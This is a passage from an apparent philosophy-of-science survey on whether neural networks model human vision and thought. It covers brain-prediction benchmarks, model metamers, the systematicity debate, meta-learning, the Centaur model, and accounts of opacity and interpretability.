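Even if prediction scores kept rising, they would not establish the second premise. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) borrows an example from Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin, in which a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock although the two work in entirely different ways.

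The two exclusive-or networks from the first section show how this can happen with a linear map. In the hand-made network, h₁ stands for "at least one" and h₂ for "both". The trained network's only hidden unit, n, stands for "neither". If we treat n as either on or off, then n = 1 − h₁ on all four inputs, so the hand-made network predicts n perfectly. The fit reveals something the networks share, since both detect whether any input is on. But it doesn't show that they handle two active inputs differently, the hand-made network through h₂ and the trained one through direct links from input to output. Fitting in the opposite direction would reveal a difference, because no linear map from n reproduces h₂.

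Something similar can happen with real recordings. Bowers and colleagues describe experiments by Marin Dujmović and others, who added small patches of pixels to photographs so that a patch's position gave away the category. Networks learned to classify by the patches and largely ignored the objects. The experimenters then compared these networks with monkey IT using representational similarity analysis, which measures how differently each system responds to the two images in every pair, then correlates the two systems' results. For some patch placements, these networks matched IT as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did. In further work, unpublished at the time, predictivity under a linear map also rose sharply when the images contained the patches.

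In natural photographs, shape and texture usually go together, so a network that relies on texture could predict neurons that respond to shape. Bowers and colleagues add that networks whose activity varies along more independent dimensions tend to predict brain activity better, whatever their design or training, perhaps because the linear map has more features to combine. Even untrained networks, which cannot recognise anything, often predict brain activity fairly well.

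These examples reflect a complaint about the method: a benchmark like Brain-Score averages over images that differ in many ways at once, so a high score does not show which property of the images produced it. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one property and predict the effect. For example, people shown an image with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant call it a cat, while many networks classify it by its texture. Either answer would be informative about the network. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) discusses this line of criticism and states its underlying principle, that data agreeing with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had practically no chance of exposing the claim's flaws.

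The benchmarks also had practical weaknesses. In 2022, Brain-Score's ranking for IT was based on five studies of three monkeys in total. Scores on its two tests for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, had a correlation of only 0.42, and one network ranked in the top ten on one test but outside the top 110 on the other. The eight datasets of Gokce and colleagues reduce this problem but do not address the complaint about method.

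The article drew dozens of published commentaries. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, replied that networks are a language for expressing hypotheses about the brain. On this view, a texture-reading network's failure counts against that network, and researchers can state a better hypothesis in the same language. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, stressed how quickly networks improve and argued that a good model should explain, predict and work on actual images, and that none of these should take priority.

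That last requirement excludes most of psychology's own models of vision. Bowers and colleagues pointed to Irving Biederman's theory that people recognise objects by their component shapes. The theory accounts for many experimental findings but cannot be run on a photograph. In reply to the commentaries, Bowers and colleagues denied wanting researchers to abandon networks. They rejected the ability to process images as a minimum requirement for models, and maintained that the first purpose of a model should be to explain.

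The reply that networks are a language seems right, but it defends using networks, not the inference from high scores. Controlled comparisons between networks partly answer the objection. When Raugel and colleagues change only the training images, they learn what difference those images make, but not which features of a test image the match depends on.

Even a network that passes a controlled test may not share a mechanism with people. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* reports that people and networks responded alike when the experimenters varied the energy of the stimulus. The researchers note that the stimulus, rather than a shared mechanism, might be causing the similarity.

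### Images that a network cannot tell apart

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test that does not depend on a fitted map. Two physically different stimuli are metamers for a system if they produce the same response at some stage of the system. In the staircase network, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) are metamers at the hidden layer, since both give h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. From that layer on, the network has no information about which switch is up.

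To make metamers for a large network, Feather and colleagues start with an image of random noise and a photograph of, say, a bird. They adjust the noise image step by step to shrink the difference between the activity the two images produce at a chosen layer. They use gradient descent, as in training, but change the pixels instead of the weights. When the activity at that layer nearly matches, the activity in later layers does too, and the network classifies the altered noise as a bird. If the network discards only information that people also discard when they recognise objects, people should see a bird too.

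People recognised the metamers made from early layers. For those made from late layers, many of which looked like noise, people choosing among 16 categories did little better than guessing. Five of the networks had ranked between 1st and 59th on a neural prediction benchmark, three of them in the top four. Results were similar for networks trained on speech, trained without labels, or trained to rely less on texture. Training networks on images with tiny alterations designed to fool them helped a good deal, but people still recognised the late-layer metamers much less well than natural images.

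A metamer exposes a fault that the usual scores can miss. Since the photograph and its metamer give the same z, the formula w·z + b predicts the same neural response to both, whatever the fitted weights. But if a person sees a bird in one and noise in the other, their brain must respond differently to the two images somewhere. Wherever the responses differ, the map is wrong about at least one of the images. Benchmarks built from ordinary images contain no such pairs, so it is unsurprising that Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation, across 26 vision networks, between Brain-Score results and how well people recognised the metamers.

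The test has limits. A model that copied its input would pass, since its only metamer for an image is the image itself. A network that fails might still use some of the brain's features, along with others that the brain lacks. Each person might also have metamers that nobody else would recognise, but no one can check, because making them requires full access to the brain's activity. Feather and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the networks' failures. They reason that changes to training and design reduced the mismatch considerably, so a recognition system need not have such a large one.

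### Mapping a model's parts onto the brain's parts

The third premise depends on what a model must share with a system in order to explain it. *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (Kaplan and Craver, 2011) argues that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than just redescribing it, only if the model's elements plausibly map onto those of the mechanism responsible. The model's variables must correspond to the mechanism's parts, to what those parts do or to how they are organised, and the dependencies between variables must correspond to causal relations between the parts. The digital clock fails this test as a model of the mechanical one because nothing in it corresponds to the spring or the gears.

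Image-recognising networks correspond poorly to the brain at the level of individual cells. The linear map combines the outputs of thousands of units to predict one neuron, and a cortical neuron does more than a unit. Convolutional networks also apply identical weights at every position in an image, and the brain cannot copy connections this way. The correspondence is more plausible for larger parts, since early layers tend to predict early visual areas best and later layers tend to predict later ones. In the DINOv3 study, though, the correlation between the depth of the best layer and a region's distance from V1 was only 0.38, and Bowers and colleagues cite one study of human scans in which the usual ordering did not appear.

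Some philosophers reject the mapping requirement. In *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (2015), Ross argues that some good explanations in neuroscience are minimal models, which explain why systems with different parts behave alike by showing that the differences don't affect the behavior. As Ross reads them, Kaplan and Craver also hold that the more relevant detail a model includes, the better it explains, whereas a minimal model explains by leaving detail out. Mazviita Chirimuuta raised related difficulties for the requirement in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (2014), drawing on computational neuroscience.

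Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, accept that explaining a brain system means describing its parts, their organisation and their activities, and argue that certain networks do this at a suitable level of abstraction. The description may leave out detail, but it must keep enough for the model to run and produce behaviour. Researchers must also map the model onto a brain by the same principles they use to map one animal's brain onto another's.

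There is a good reason for the second condition. Two monkeys do not have matching neurons, so if models had to correspond neuron for neuron, even one monkey's brain could not serve as a model of another's. Neuroscientists compare animals by brain area and by the activity of whole populations of cells, and it would be arbitrary to hold networks to a stricter standard.

A network can still fail this standard, and metamers suggest that the networks Feather and colleagues tested do fail it to some extent. People can generally recognise the photograph but not its late-layer metamer, so another person's brain would register a difference that the network has discarded. Whether a network passes also depends heavily on how flexible a map the standard allows, as the exclusive-or example shows. Cao and Yamins's defence shows that a network could explain part of the brain without resembling it cell by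 cell. Whether a particular network does so is an empirical question, and a high predictivity score is only part of the evidence.

Another response is to build models whose parts correspond to the brain's from the start. In *Functional Whole-Brain Models*, Senden, Dalla Porta and colleagues (2026) observe that biology constrains most deep networks only weakly, which makes it hard to tell brain-like principles from side effects of engineering. Detailed brain simulations reproduce the brain's activity, but most cannot perform a task. Senden and colleagues propose models that take their wiring from measured brain connections and also learn to see, reason and act. Several groups have built partial versions, but no one has yet built a model of the whole brain that meets all their criteria.

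Even if scientists knew exactly how a network works, they would still need these comparisons. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cautions that a mechanism found in a model gives scientists a hypothesis about the outside world that they still have to test there.

### Whether capable systems converge

A network whose parts map badly onto the brain's might still help to explain the brain by showing why neurons have the properties they do, which is an explanation at the highest of Marr's levels. If training on object recognition reliably produces IT-like responses and training on other tasks does not, that is a reason to think IT responds as it does because animals need to recognise objects. But networks trained without labels have since matched the brain well too, which weakens that conclusion.

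One interpretation of such results is that the task hardly matters. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and others proposed in 2024, holds that sufficiently capable systems converge on the same representation because they all recover the structure of the same world. A related view, named after the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, holds that good representations are all alike and that a representation found in only one system reflects an error particular to that system. Some of the evidence fits these views, such as Gokce and colleagues' finding that networks of very different designs predicted brain activity about equally well once they had enough training.

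Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used "umwelt" to mean the part of the world that an organism can sense and that matters to it. A bee's umwelt, for example, includes ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not the color red. According to the hypothesis, a system's representations depend on its senses, surroundings, goals and resources, and two systems share representations to the extent that these constraints overlap. On this view, networks match human brains because people take the photographs, name the categories and borrow ideas from human vision when designing the networks. The apparent convergence could then result from testing mostly human-like systems with metrics flexible enough to hide the remaining differences.

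Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of the same network on ten million images each, one on ordinary photographs, one on satellite pictures, and one on microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like with training, but the one trained on ordinary photographs ended up clearly the most brain-like, both in early visual areas and in most others. Bosch and colleagues predict this kind of partial overlap. A defender of convergence could answer that satellite and microscope images reveal less of the world, so the networks trained on them have not yet converged as far.

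The metamer results fit neither view well. Networks rarely recognised the late-layer metamers of other standard networks, which shows that systems trained on much the same images can still discard different information. That counts against full convergence, at least so far. But Bosch and colleagues hold that the important differences between systems are systematic and adaptive, and the differences found with metamers look more like the errors specific to each network that the *Anna Karenina* view describes. The preference for texture over shape is better evidence for Bosch and colleagues' position, because many networks have it and people do not.

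The two hypotheses are hard to separate with current data, because Bosch and colleagues allow that a few representations may be universal and their opponents can attribute any difference to insufficient scale. But the hypotheses have different consequences for neuroscience. If every capable system ends up with the same representations, researchers can learn little from a network's match with the brain about which task or surroundings shaped the brain. If constraints determine the outcome, researchers can vary them one at a time to see which make a network more like a human brain and which make it more like a mouse's.

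## Whether neural networks can serve as models of thinking

Cognitive scientists usually compare networks with what people say, choose and learn rather than with brain recordings. Some propose networks as theories of thinking itself. The best-known objection to that proposal concerns how being able to think one thing makes a person able to think others.

### The systematicity argument

In 1988, when connectionism was spreading quickly through psychology, Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level where it represents the world. Their argument has four premises:

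1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. This is not an accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. Structured symbols explain it. If both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, a mind that can form one can form the other.
4. Nothing about a network of weighted connections requires its representations to have such parts.

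A network could still contain structured symbols if someone built them in, but the explanation would then rest on the symbols, and the network would only implement them. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, presents this as a dilemma. If connectionism cannot explain systematicity, it fails as a theory of the mind, and if it explains systematicity by implementing symbols, it is not an alternative to symbolic theories.

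Fodor and Pylyshyn support the first premise by imagining someone who learns English from a phrase book. This person could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A native speaker who can say one can always say the other. Similarly, they expect that an animal that can learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle can also learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger.

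The fourth premise is easiest to see in a network with one unit for each thought. Its builder could include a unit for "John loves Mary" but not one for "Mary loves John", and the network would run just as well.

Networks may still behave systematically. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) imagine a language with only four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind could store these as a list and use all four perfectly. But if every mind that speaks the language has all four, the list cannot explain why no speaker has only three.

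The third premise is weaker than it looks. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts an objection by the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, who argued that symbol systems do not guarantee systematicity either. A designer can add a rule that lets only "John" fill the first place in "loves". Goodale and Mascarenhas accept this, but point out that a symbol system is systematic unless such a rule is added. The argument is then that symbols explain the same fact with fewer additions to the theory, which may be a good reason to prefer them but does not prove that the mind uses them.

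### Smolensky's and Chalmers's replies

Paul Smolensky replied that a network can represent structure without giving each part its own units. In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, he assigns a pattern of activity to each role in a structure and to each thing that can fill a role. Multiplying each number in a filler's pattern by each number in a role's pattern binds the two and gives a grid called the tensor product. The sum of these grids represents the whole structure.

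Suppose John is (1, 2), Mary is (2, 1), the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of loved one is (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, "John loves Mary" is

John ⊗ lover + Mary ⊗ loved = [1 1; 2 2] + [2 −2; 1 −1] = [3 −1; 3 1]

where a semicolon separates the rows. "Mary loves John" comes out as [3 1; 3 −1], so four units can represent both thoughts and keep them apart. To find out who the lover is, one multiplies each row of the first grid by the lover pattern, adds up and halves the result. This gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is John. No single unit stands for John, yet the network can recover him exactly, provided that no role pattern is a weighted sum of the others.

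Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that this shows only that a network can be systematic. The same architecture would allow a network that can represent aRb only if it can represent some unrelated thought. They said an explanation must show why systematicity holds as a law. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, Smolensky himself accepted that making a network systematic takes considerable ingenuity.

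Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's case against networks must be faulty because it would also rule out networks that implement symbol systems. Everyone agrees that networks can implement such systems, and those that do have structured representations, but no step in the argument exempts them. According to Chalmers, the mistake is to extend a conclusion about networks with one unit per concept to networks that spread each concept over many units, where the pattern for a concept can change with its place in a sentence.

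Chalmers also ran an experiment in which one network learned to compress sentences such as "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John" into patterns over 13 units. A second network was trained on 75 pairs to turn the pattern for an active sentence directly into the pattern for its passive version. The second network then correctly transformed all 50 remaining active sentences without taking any of them apart into words. This is a counterexample to Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that processes can respond to structure only if the parts are explicitly present.

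The demonstration is small. The second network trained on 60 per cent of all possible sentences, and Chalmers concedes that people need far fewer. The compressing network had also trained on every sentence, including the test sentences.

Chalmers answered the demand for a law by arguing that a human brain wired differently might not be systematic either, yet nobody concludes that human systematicity is an accident. He thought the test should be whether systems that develop under normal conditions become systematic, but he admitted that connectionists had no account of development that would show this.

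### Training networks to be systematic

Thirty years later, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) proposed a training method that might fill that gap, and claimed to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. The network was a transformer, the kind behind large language models, and was trained on a long series of tiny invented languages. In one, "dax" might mean a red disc, "fep" a blue disc and "dax blicket" three red discs, and the network has to work out that "fep blicket" means three blue discs. Its weights stay fixed during the test, so it must infer each new language from the examples it is given.

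*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) explains that a method that reliably produces systematic networks would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn. A single systematic network would not be enough, because they never denied that one could exist.

Two recent studies show that this method does not. Goodale and Mascarenhas gave the best-performing version of the network 100 new phrases in Lake and Baroni's test language, trying every assignment of words to colours. It got 51 phrases right under every assignment and 25 right under none. On one phrase, it succeeded 62 per cent of the time when green was the colour it had seen only in isolation, but 16 per cent of the time when that colour was yellow. The training languages had contained rules that produce two to eight discs, and the network could not learn a rule to repeat a disc nine times, or even once. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network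 without rules of length four, it could not reliably learn "repeat four times".

A defender can attribute some of this to unfamiliar material, since Lake and Baroni expected success only on languages like those in training. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) report a failure that this reply does not cover. Their copy of the network scored 95.2 per cent on the standard test. They then taught it a language with two familiar kinds of rule, f, which reverses the order of its arguments, and g, which keeps it. When a phrase combined the rules in the order f, g, f, the network never gave the right answer. Yet when they posed the inner and outer steps as separate questions, it got both right in 98.8 per cent of cases. It also answered phrases of the same length perfectly when they used f three times,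 so length alone cannot explain the failure.

Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the network fits new words into structures it was trained on, and has not learned the rules. The network's scores also support this. It scored 95 per cent on new pairings of familiar rule components, but between 13 and 45 per cent when a rule changed a feature that had stayed constant in training, such as the position of the operator.

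Nobody has yet tested people on the hardest of the new phrases. The networks are also small and do only one artificial task, so the results are weak evidence of what large language models can do. Lake and Baroni reported that GPT-4 scored only 58 per cent on their task, but that model is long out of date. Even a perfect score today would not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's question, which was what makes systematic thought reliable. Willkomm and colleagues suggest repeating their test after broader training, to see whether the failure disappears or only moves to more complicated phrases.

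### Buckner on abstraction

Neural networks may help explain where general concepts come from. Empiricists such as John Locke held that people form general ideas, such as that of a triangle, from experience of particular examples. George Berkeley objected that nobody can form an idea of a triangle that is neither equilateral nor scalene and yet stands for both. Cameron Buckner argued in 2018 that deep convolutional networks, which are widely used to process images, show how a general category can arise from particular examples.

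*Deep Learning* describes how a layer slides small filters over an image, sets negative results to zero, and passes on only the largest result from each neighbourhood. For example, if a row of four pixels has brightness 0, 0, 1, 1, a filter that subtracts each pixel's brightness from that of the pixel to its right gives 0, 1, 0, and the largest value is 1. If the edge is one pixel further left, the row is 0, 1, 1, 1 and the filter gives 1, 0, 0, so the largest value is still 1. The next layer therefore receives the information that there is an edge, but not its exact position. If a second filter detects edges from bright to dark, and the layer takes the larger of the two filters' results, the edge's direction is lost as well.

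Later layers do the same with angles, shapes and objects. Buckner argues that the network needs a series of transformations that remove nuisance variation, meaning differences that do not matter to the category, rather than a picture of a triangle in general. It learns the filters from examples.

Such a network is built on the assumptions that the same feature can occur anywhere and that its exact position is unimportant, so it is not a blank slate. An empiricist can accept these assumptions because they are general and contain no knowledge of triangles or dogs. However, convolutional networks are no better than other designs at coping with objects that are partly hidden or lit differently. Deep networks can also memorise large sets of images with random labels, so success on the training examples is not evidence of abstraction. The networks that classify by texture, discussed in the previous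 section, also show that a network can learn to ignore what people attend to. Buckner's case is therefore good evidence that learning can produce one kind of abstraction, mostly in perception, but weaker evidence that people learn their concepts this way.

### The new associationism

In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) compares how neural networks and people learn. Associationism is the old view that minds learn by gradually strengthening and weakening links in response to experience. Rothschild argues that modern AI partly vindicates this view, because systems that look very different all rely on supervised learning, in which training reduces the difference between a network's output and a target.

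People do not have to supply the training targets. A language model learns to predict a word, and the text contains the right one. An image generator learns to predict the noise that engineers have added to a picture, and can then make a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Chess is harder because the only clear signal comes at the end of the game. In temporal difference learning, the system estimates its chances in each position and uses a later estimate as the target for an earlier one. If it rates a position at 0.5 and the next one at 0.7, it raises the first estimate a little towards 0.7.

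The resemblance to animal learning is close in one respect. In the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, from 1972, the association between a signal and food changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

where α and β set the speed of learning, λ is the strength of association that the food can support, and ΣV is the prediction from all the signals present. This is the error-correction rule for a simple output unit in different notation. If a bell already predicts the food fully, the error is zero, and a light added later gains no association.

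Rothschild does not claim that association explains everything. When a trained language model works through a problem, the process looks more like reasoning than conditioning. Networks also depend on designs that no associationist had imagined. A shared learning mechanism also does not show that people start without built-in expectations about number or other minds, and Rothschild is more cautious on this point than Buckner, who is an empiricist.

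Rothschild describes learning at the highest of Marr's levels, hoping to draw analogies with minds that are "not hostage to implementational details". That works for the broad claim that both brains and networks learn by predicting and correcting errors. But the claim that one gradual, error-correcting rule operates across vision, language and games describes a procedure, and whether brains use it depends on how their synapses work, which is an implementational detail. Rothschild cites evidence that dopamine signals in mammals track errors in predicted reward. But one general signal is much less specific than backpropagation's separate correction for every weight, and nobody knows whether brains have an equivalent.

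Biological detail may also affect what a system learns. In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) discuss an exclusive-or task with a third input that reveals the answer. When this hint is large, a network with one hidden layer reads the answer from it, using two hidden units. When the hint is small, the network does not rely on it and uses a separate unit for each of the four cases. Whittington and Dorrell show that the energy each solution uses can account for the switch. An energy limit, which every brain has, can therefore help determine which procedure a learner adopts.

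They still think that surprisingly few such details matter. They guess that spikes, dendrites and the rules by which synapses change seldom determine the brain's algorithms, though they say this thesis is far from substantiated. If they are right, Rothschild can ignore most of the biology. But that would be a discovery about brains, which no one can establish in advance by choosing an abstract description.

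### Centaur

Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and others presented in *Nature* in 2025, is an ambitious attempt to model human behaviour with a neural network. Their article, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, starts from the criticism that psychological theories each cover only one area. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people choose between risky options but not how they learn or plan.

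The researchers built Centaur by further training Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, on Psych-101. This collection of written transcripts from 160 psychology experiments contains more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. The model predicts a participant's next choice from the instructions and what the participant has done so far. The researchers left the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones.

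The researchers tested Centaur on participants whose data they had held back, and scored it by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each person's actual choice, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for existing psychological models, each designed for its own kind of task. Centaur therefore gave the actual choice a typical probability of about 64 per cent (e^−0.44), against 57 per cent for the psychological models. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story or structure.

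Critics accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that it is a theory of what it predicts. According to prospect theory, people weigh losses more than equal gains, and anyone can test this claim in a new situation. Centaur's weights contain no such claim that people can read. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues also found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test where people manage about seven. A theory of human memory has to explain why people recall only about seven, and a model that imitates people's choices without sharing the limits behind them cannot do that.

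Goodale and Mascarenhas make a similar complaint about Lake and Baroni, who trained one version of their network partly on people's answers to the same task. That network's human-like mistakes are therefore unsurprising. Centaur's results on altered experiments are more impressive, but they too show that it has learned regularities in behaviour, which many mechanisms could produce.

### From behaving like a person to working like one

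Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin examined the underlying inference in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023): if a network works like a person, it will behave like one; it does behave like one, so it works like a person. As a deduction, this is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Rain makes the street wet, but a wet street does not prove that it has rained, because someone may have washed it.

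Most scientists who infer a shared mechanism from shared behaviour mean that it is the best explanation, not that it follows deductively. This can be a reasonable argument, but its strength depends on whether other mechanisms would have produced the same behaviour in the tests so far. The list of four sentences shows that a very different mechanism can match a small set of behaviour exactly. The 95.2 per cent score looked like evidence of learned rules until Willkomm and colleagues tested phrases for which rules and practised patterns give different answers.

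Inferring a lack of competence from mistakes also needs care. Hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", but Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute this to limited memory, not to ignorance of the grammar. They distinguish competence, what someone knows, from performance on a particular occasion. Likewise, a mistake counts against a network's competence only when the experimenter has ruled out limits like these, as Willkomm and colleagues did for length.

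Networks can contribute to the study of thinking without working like people. A single example can refute a claim that something is impossible, as Chalmers's 50 sentences did. In 2002 the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that there were principled reasons why such models cannot explain structured thinking. Rothschild considers that no longer plausible, and the success of language models is enough to settle this point. But these models train on vastly more words than a child hears. Their success shows that a general learning mechanism can acquire a language from that much text, but leaves open whether it could do so from a child's experience.

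Researchers can also use a network to find hypotheses. Binz and colleagues did this with Centaur, using an experiment in which people chose between two products based on expert ratings. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted but a simple, explicit strategy did not, and used them to improve the strategy. The improved strategy predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and psychologists could read it and test it as an account of how people decide.

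Finally, researchers control everything a network experiences, which they can never do with a child. They can remove one kind of example and see what the network no longer learns, as Goodale and Mascarenhas did with rules of length four. When a network learns a skill, its experience and design were together sufficient for learning it. Failure is harder to interpret, since a network with a different design might have learned the skill from the same examples.

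## What it means to call a network opaque or interpretable

Critics of Centaur complained that no one can read a claim about human choice from its weights. This is usually called opacity, and computer scientists who try to remedy it say they are making a network interpretable. Both words have several meanings, and a system can be opaque in one sense and transparent in another.

### Humphreys's definitions

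Philosophers of science first took up opacity in connection with computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys holds that most simulations are essentially opaque to people because they involve too many calculations for any person or group to work through.

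Opacity in the first sense depends on who is looking and when. The staircase network is opaque to someone who has just received its nine numbers, but not a minute or two later, once that person has worked out the procedure. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity therefore comes in degrees. Study can reduce it, but not below a limit set by essential opacity. Not everyone uses the word this way. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that "opacity" can refer either to a property of an AI system or to the situation of the people dealing with it.

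People can fail to know how a system works for different reasons. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, a paper on machine learning in astrophysics, notes that opacity may come from restricted access rather than the nature of the model. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) uses Jenna Burrell's phrase "opacity as technical illiteracy" for cases where users lack the skills to examine a system, and separates this from opacity in principle, where no user or developer could understand it. Granting access removes the first kind of opacity and training removes the second, but neither removes the third.

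### Which elements are relevant

Humphreys's definitions do not specify what makes an element epistemically relevant. Roughly, a relevant element must bear on whether to believe the result, but Humphreys says only that relevance depends on the kind of process. One mathematician may regard a step in a proof as essential to the justification, while another finds it too trivial to include.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, sees a dilemma in how to divide a computation into parts when judging whether it is opaque. If we divide it into a few large parts, each is plainly relevant, but a scientist can know something about all of them. If we divide it into single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. A deep network raises the same problem. It has few enough layers to list, but most of its millions of multiplications could probably be slightly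 off without changing how it labels a photograph.

Durán and Formanek, whose proposal Beisbart discusses, avoid the dilemma by calling a computation opaque if nobody can check by hand all the steps that justify its result. They borrow the idea from the debate over the four-colour theorem, whose proof relied on a computer to examine more than 1,000 configurations. Such a computation is too long to check however we divide it.

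Checking the steps of a computation is more informative for simulations than for trained networks. A simulation is supposed to solve certain equations, so checking its steps would show whether it has solved them. A trained network has no such equations. Checking its multiplications would show that the computer had applied the weights correctly, which hardly anyone doubts. We would still not know whether an animal the network labelled a wolf is a wolf.

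### Algorithm, code and run

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, asks what there is to know about a program and distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out
- structural transparency is knowing how the code realises that algorithm
- run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data

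For the staircase network, functional transparency means knowing that it counts the 1s, and structural transparency means knowing what h₁ and h₂ contribute. Run transparency includes knowing whether a transistor failed during the run. Creel gives the example of a telescope carried by a balloon, where cosmic rays can flip stored bits. Studying the algorithm and the code would not reveal such a fault. Structural problems can also go unnoticed. When cosmologists compared two standard software packages meant to calculate the same thing, they found coding errors that the field had not known about.

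Creel argues that each kind of transparency can occur without the others, and a trained network is an example. Someone who has the weights and an input can trace the response of every unit, at least in a smaller network, and so predict the output. But they still can't say why the network classifies images successfully or how much each unit contributes, so Creel concludes that the network lacks functional transparency. This conclusion is about the procedure the network has learned, since the training algorithm is well known.

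Creel also warns against calling a program transparent because someone can trace one path through it. By that standard, a baffling program would count as transparent if one of its inputs led straight to an error message.

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli grades systems by how much of them a person can take in. A system is tractable if it consists of well-defined calculations, as all technical systems do. It is intelligible if people can inspect it piece by piece, and fathomable if someone can take in the whole at once and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Zerilli counts simple linear regression as all three. Long lists of rules and random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees, count as tractable and intelligible, while deep networks and human beings count as only tractable.

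Zerilli links intelligibility to linearity, but nonlinear systems can be intelligible too. The staircase network is nonlinear, yet anyone can work through it. Decision trees are also nonlinear, and Zerilli classes even complicated ones as intelligible. The grades make better sense if "intelligible" means that people can understand the parts one at a time.

### Knowing every step without understanding

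Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant calculation in a simulation and has checked them all. She knows that a variable exceeds 1 at one step and that it exceeded 0.8 at the step before, but she may not grasp that the earlier value is part of the reason for the later one. She also may not be able to say what would have happened if one calculation had gone differently. The simulation is not opaque to her under Humphreys's definition or Durán and Formanek's, but she still does not understand why it gave its result.

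Beisbart calls a use of a method opaque to the extent that average scientists, having set the method up and applied it for the first time, find it difficult to know and understand why the outcome arose. A method is opaque to the extent that its typical uses are. Beisbart draws on the philosopher Alison Hills, who holds that understanding requires the ability to draw conclusions about similar cases.

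The British climate model HadCM3 predicted that the global average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists can explain that figure by citing the model's starting state, its equations and the fact that the program solves them well enough. But they could not work out how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently.

An obvious objection is that scientists could run the model again. Beisbart replies that this is slow, since even a low-resolution version needed about four hours of processor time for one simulated month. This reply is weaker for trained networks, because anyone can change a word in a question to a language model and see the new answer within seconds. Beisbart also replies that repeated runs mostly teach scientists to expect rough tendencies, such as more rain when some parameter goes up, which fall short of the precise inferences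 they often need. This second reply applies better to trained networks than the first.

### Søgaard on the sources of opacity

In 2023 Anders Søgaard asked which properties of deep networks make them opaque, and began by separating two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how its parameters resulted from the training data. A doctor can likewise justify a diagnosis in two ways, by pointing to a patch on an X-ray or by comparing the patient with earlier ones.

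Søgaard lists five properties that nearly all deep networks share, each of which someone had blamed for their opacity:

- size: they have an overwhelming number of parameters
- continuity: their units pass on values from a continuous range
- nonlinearity: their outputs are not simply weighted sums of their inputs
- instrumentality: nobody has given their hidden units a meaning
- incrementality: training changes their weights in small steps, using batches of examples in a particular order

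To test whether a property makes a model opaque, Søgaard adds it to a model that people already find transparent. Søgaard starts with two such models. The first is a small decision tree, a set of nested if-else questions. In Søgaard's example, it outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders, which is the exclusive or with its outputs swapped. The second is a small Naive Bayes classifier, which combines separate probabilities for each feature of the input.

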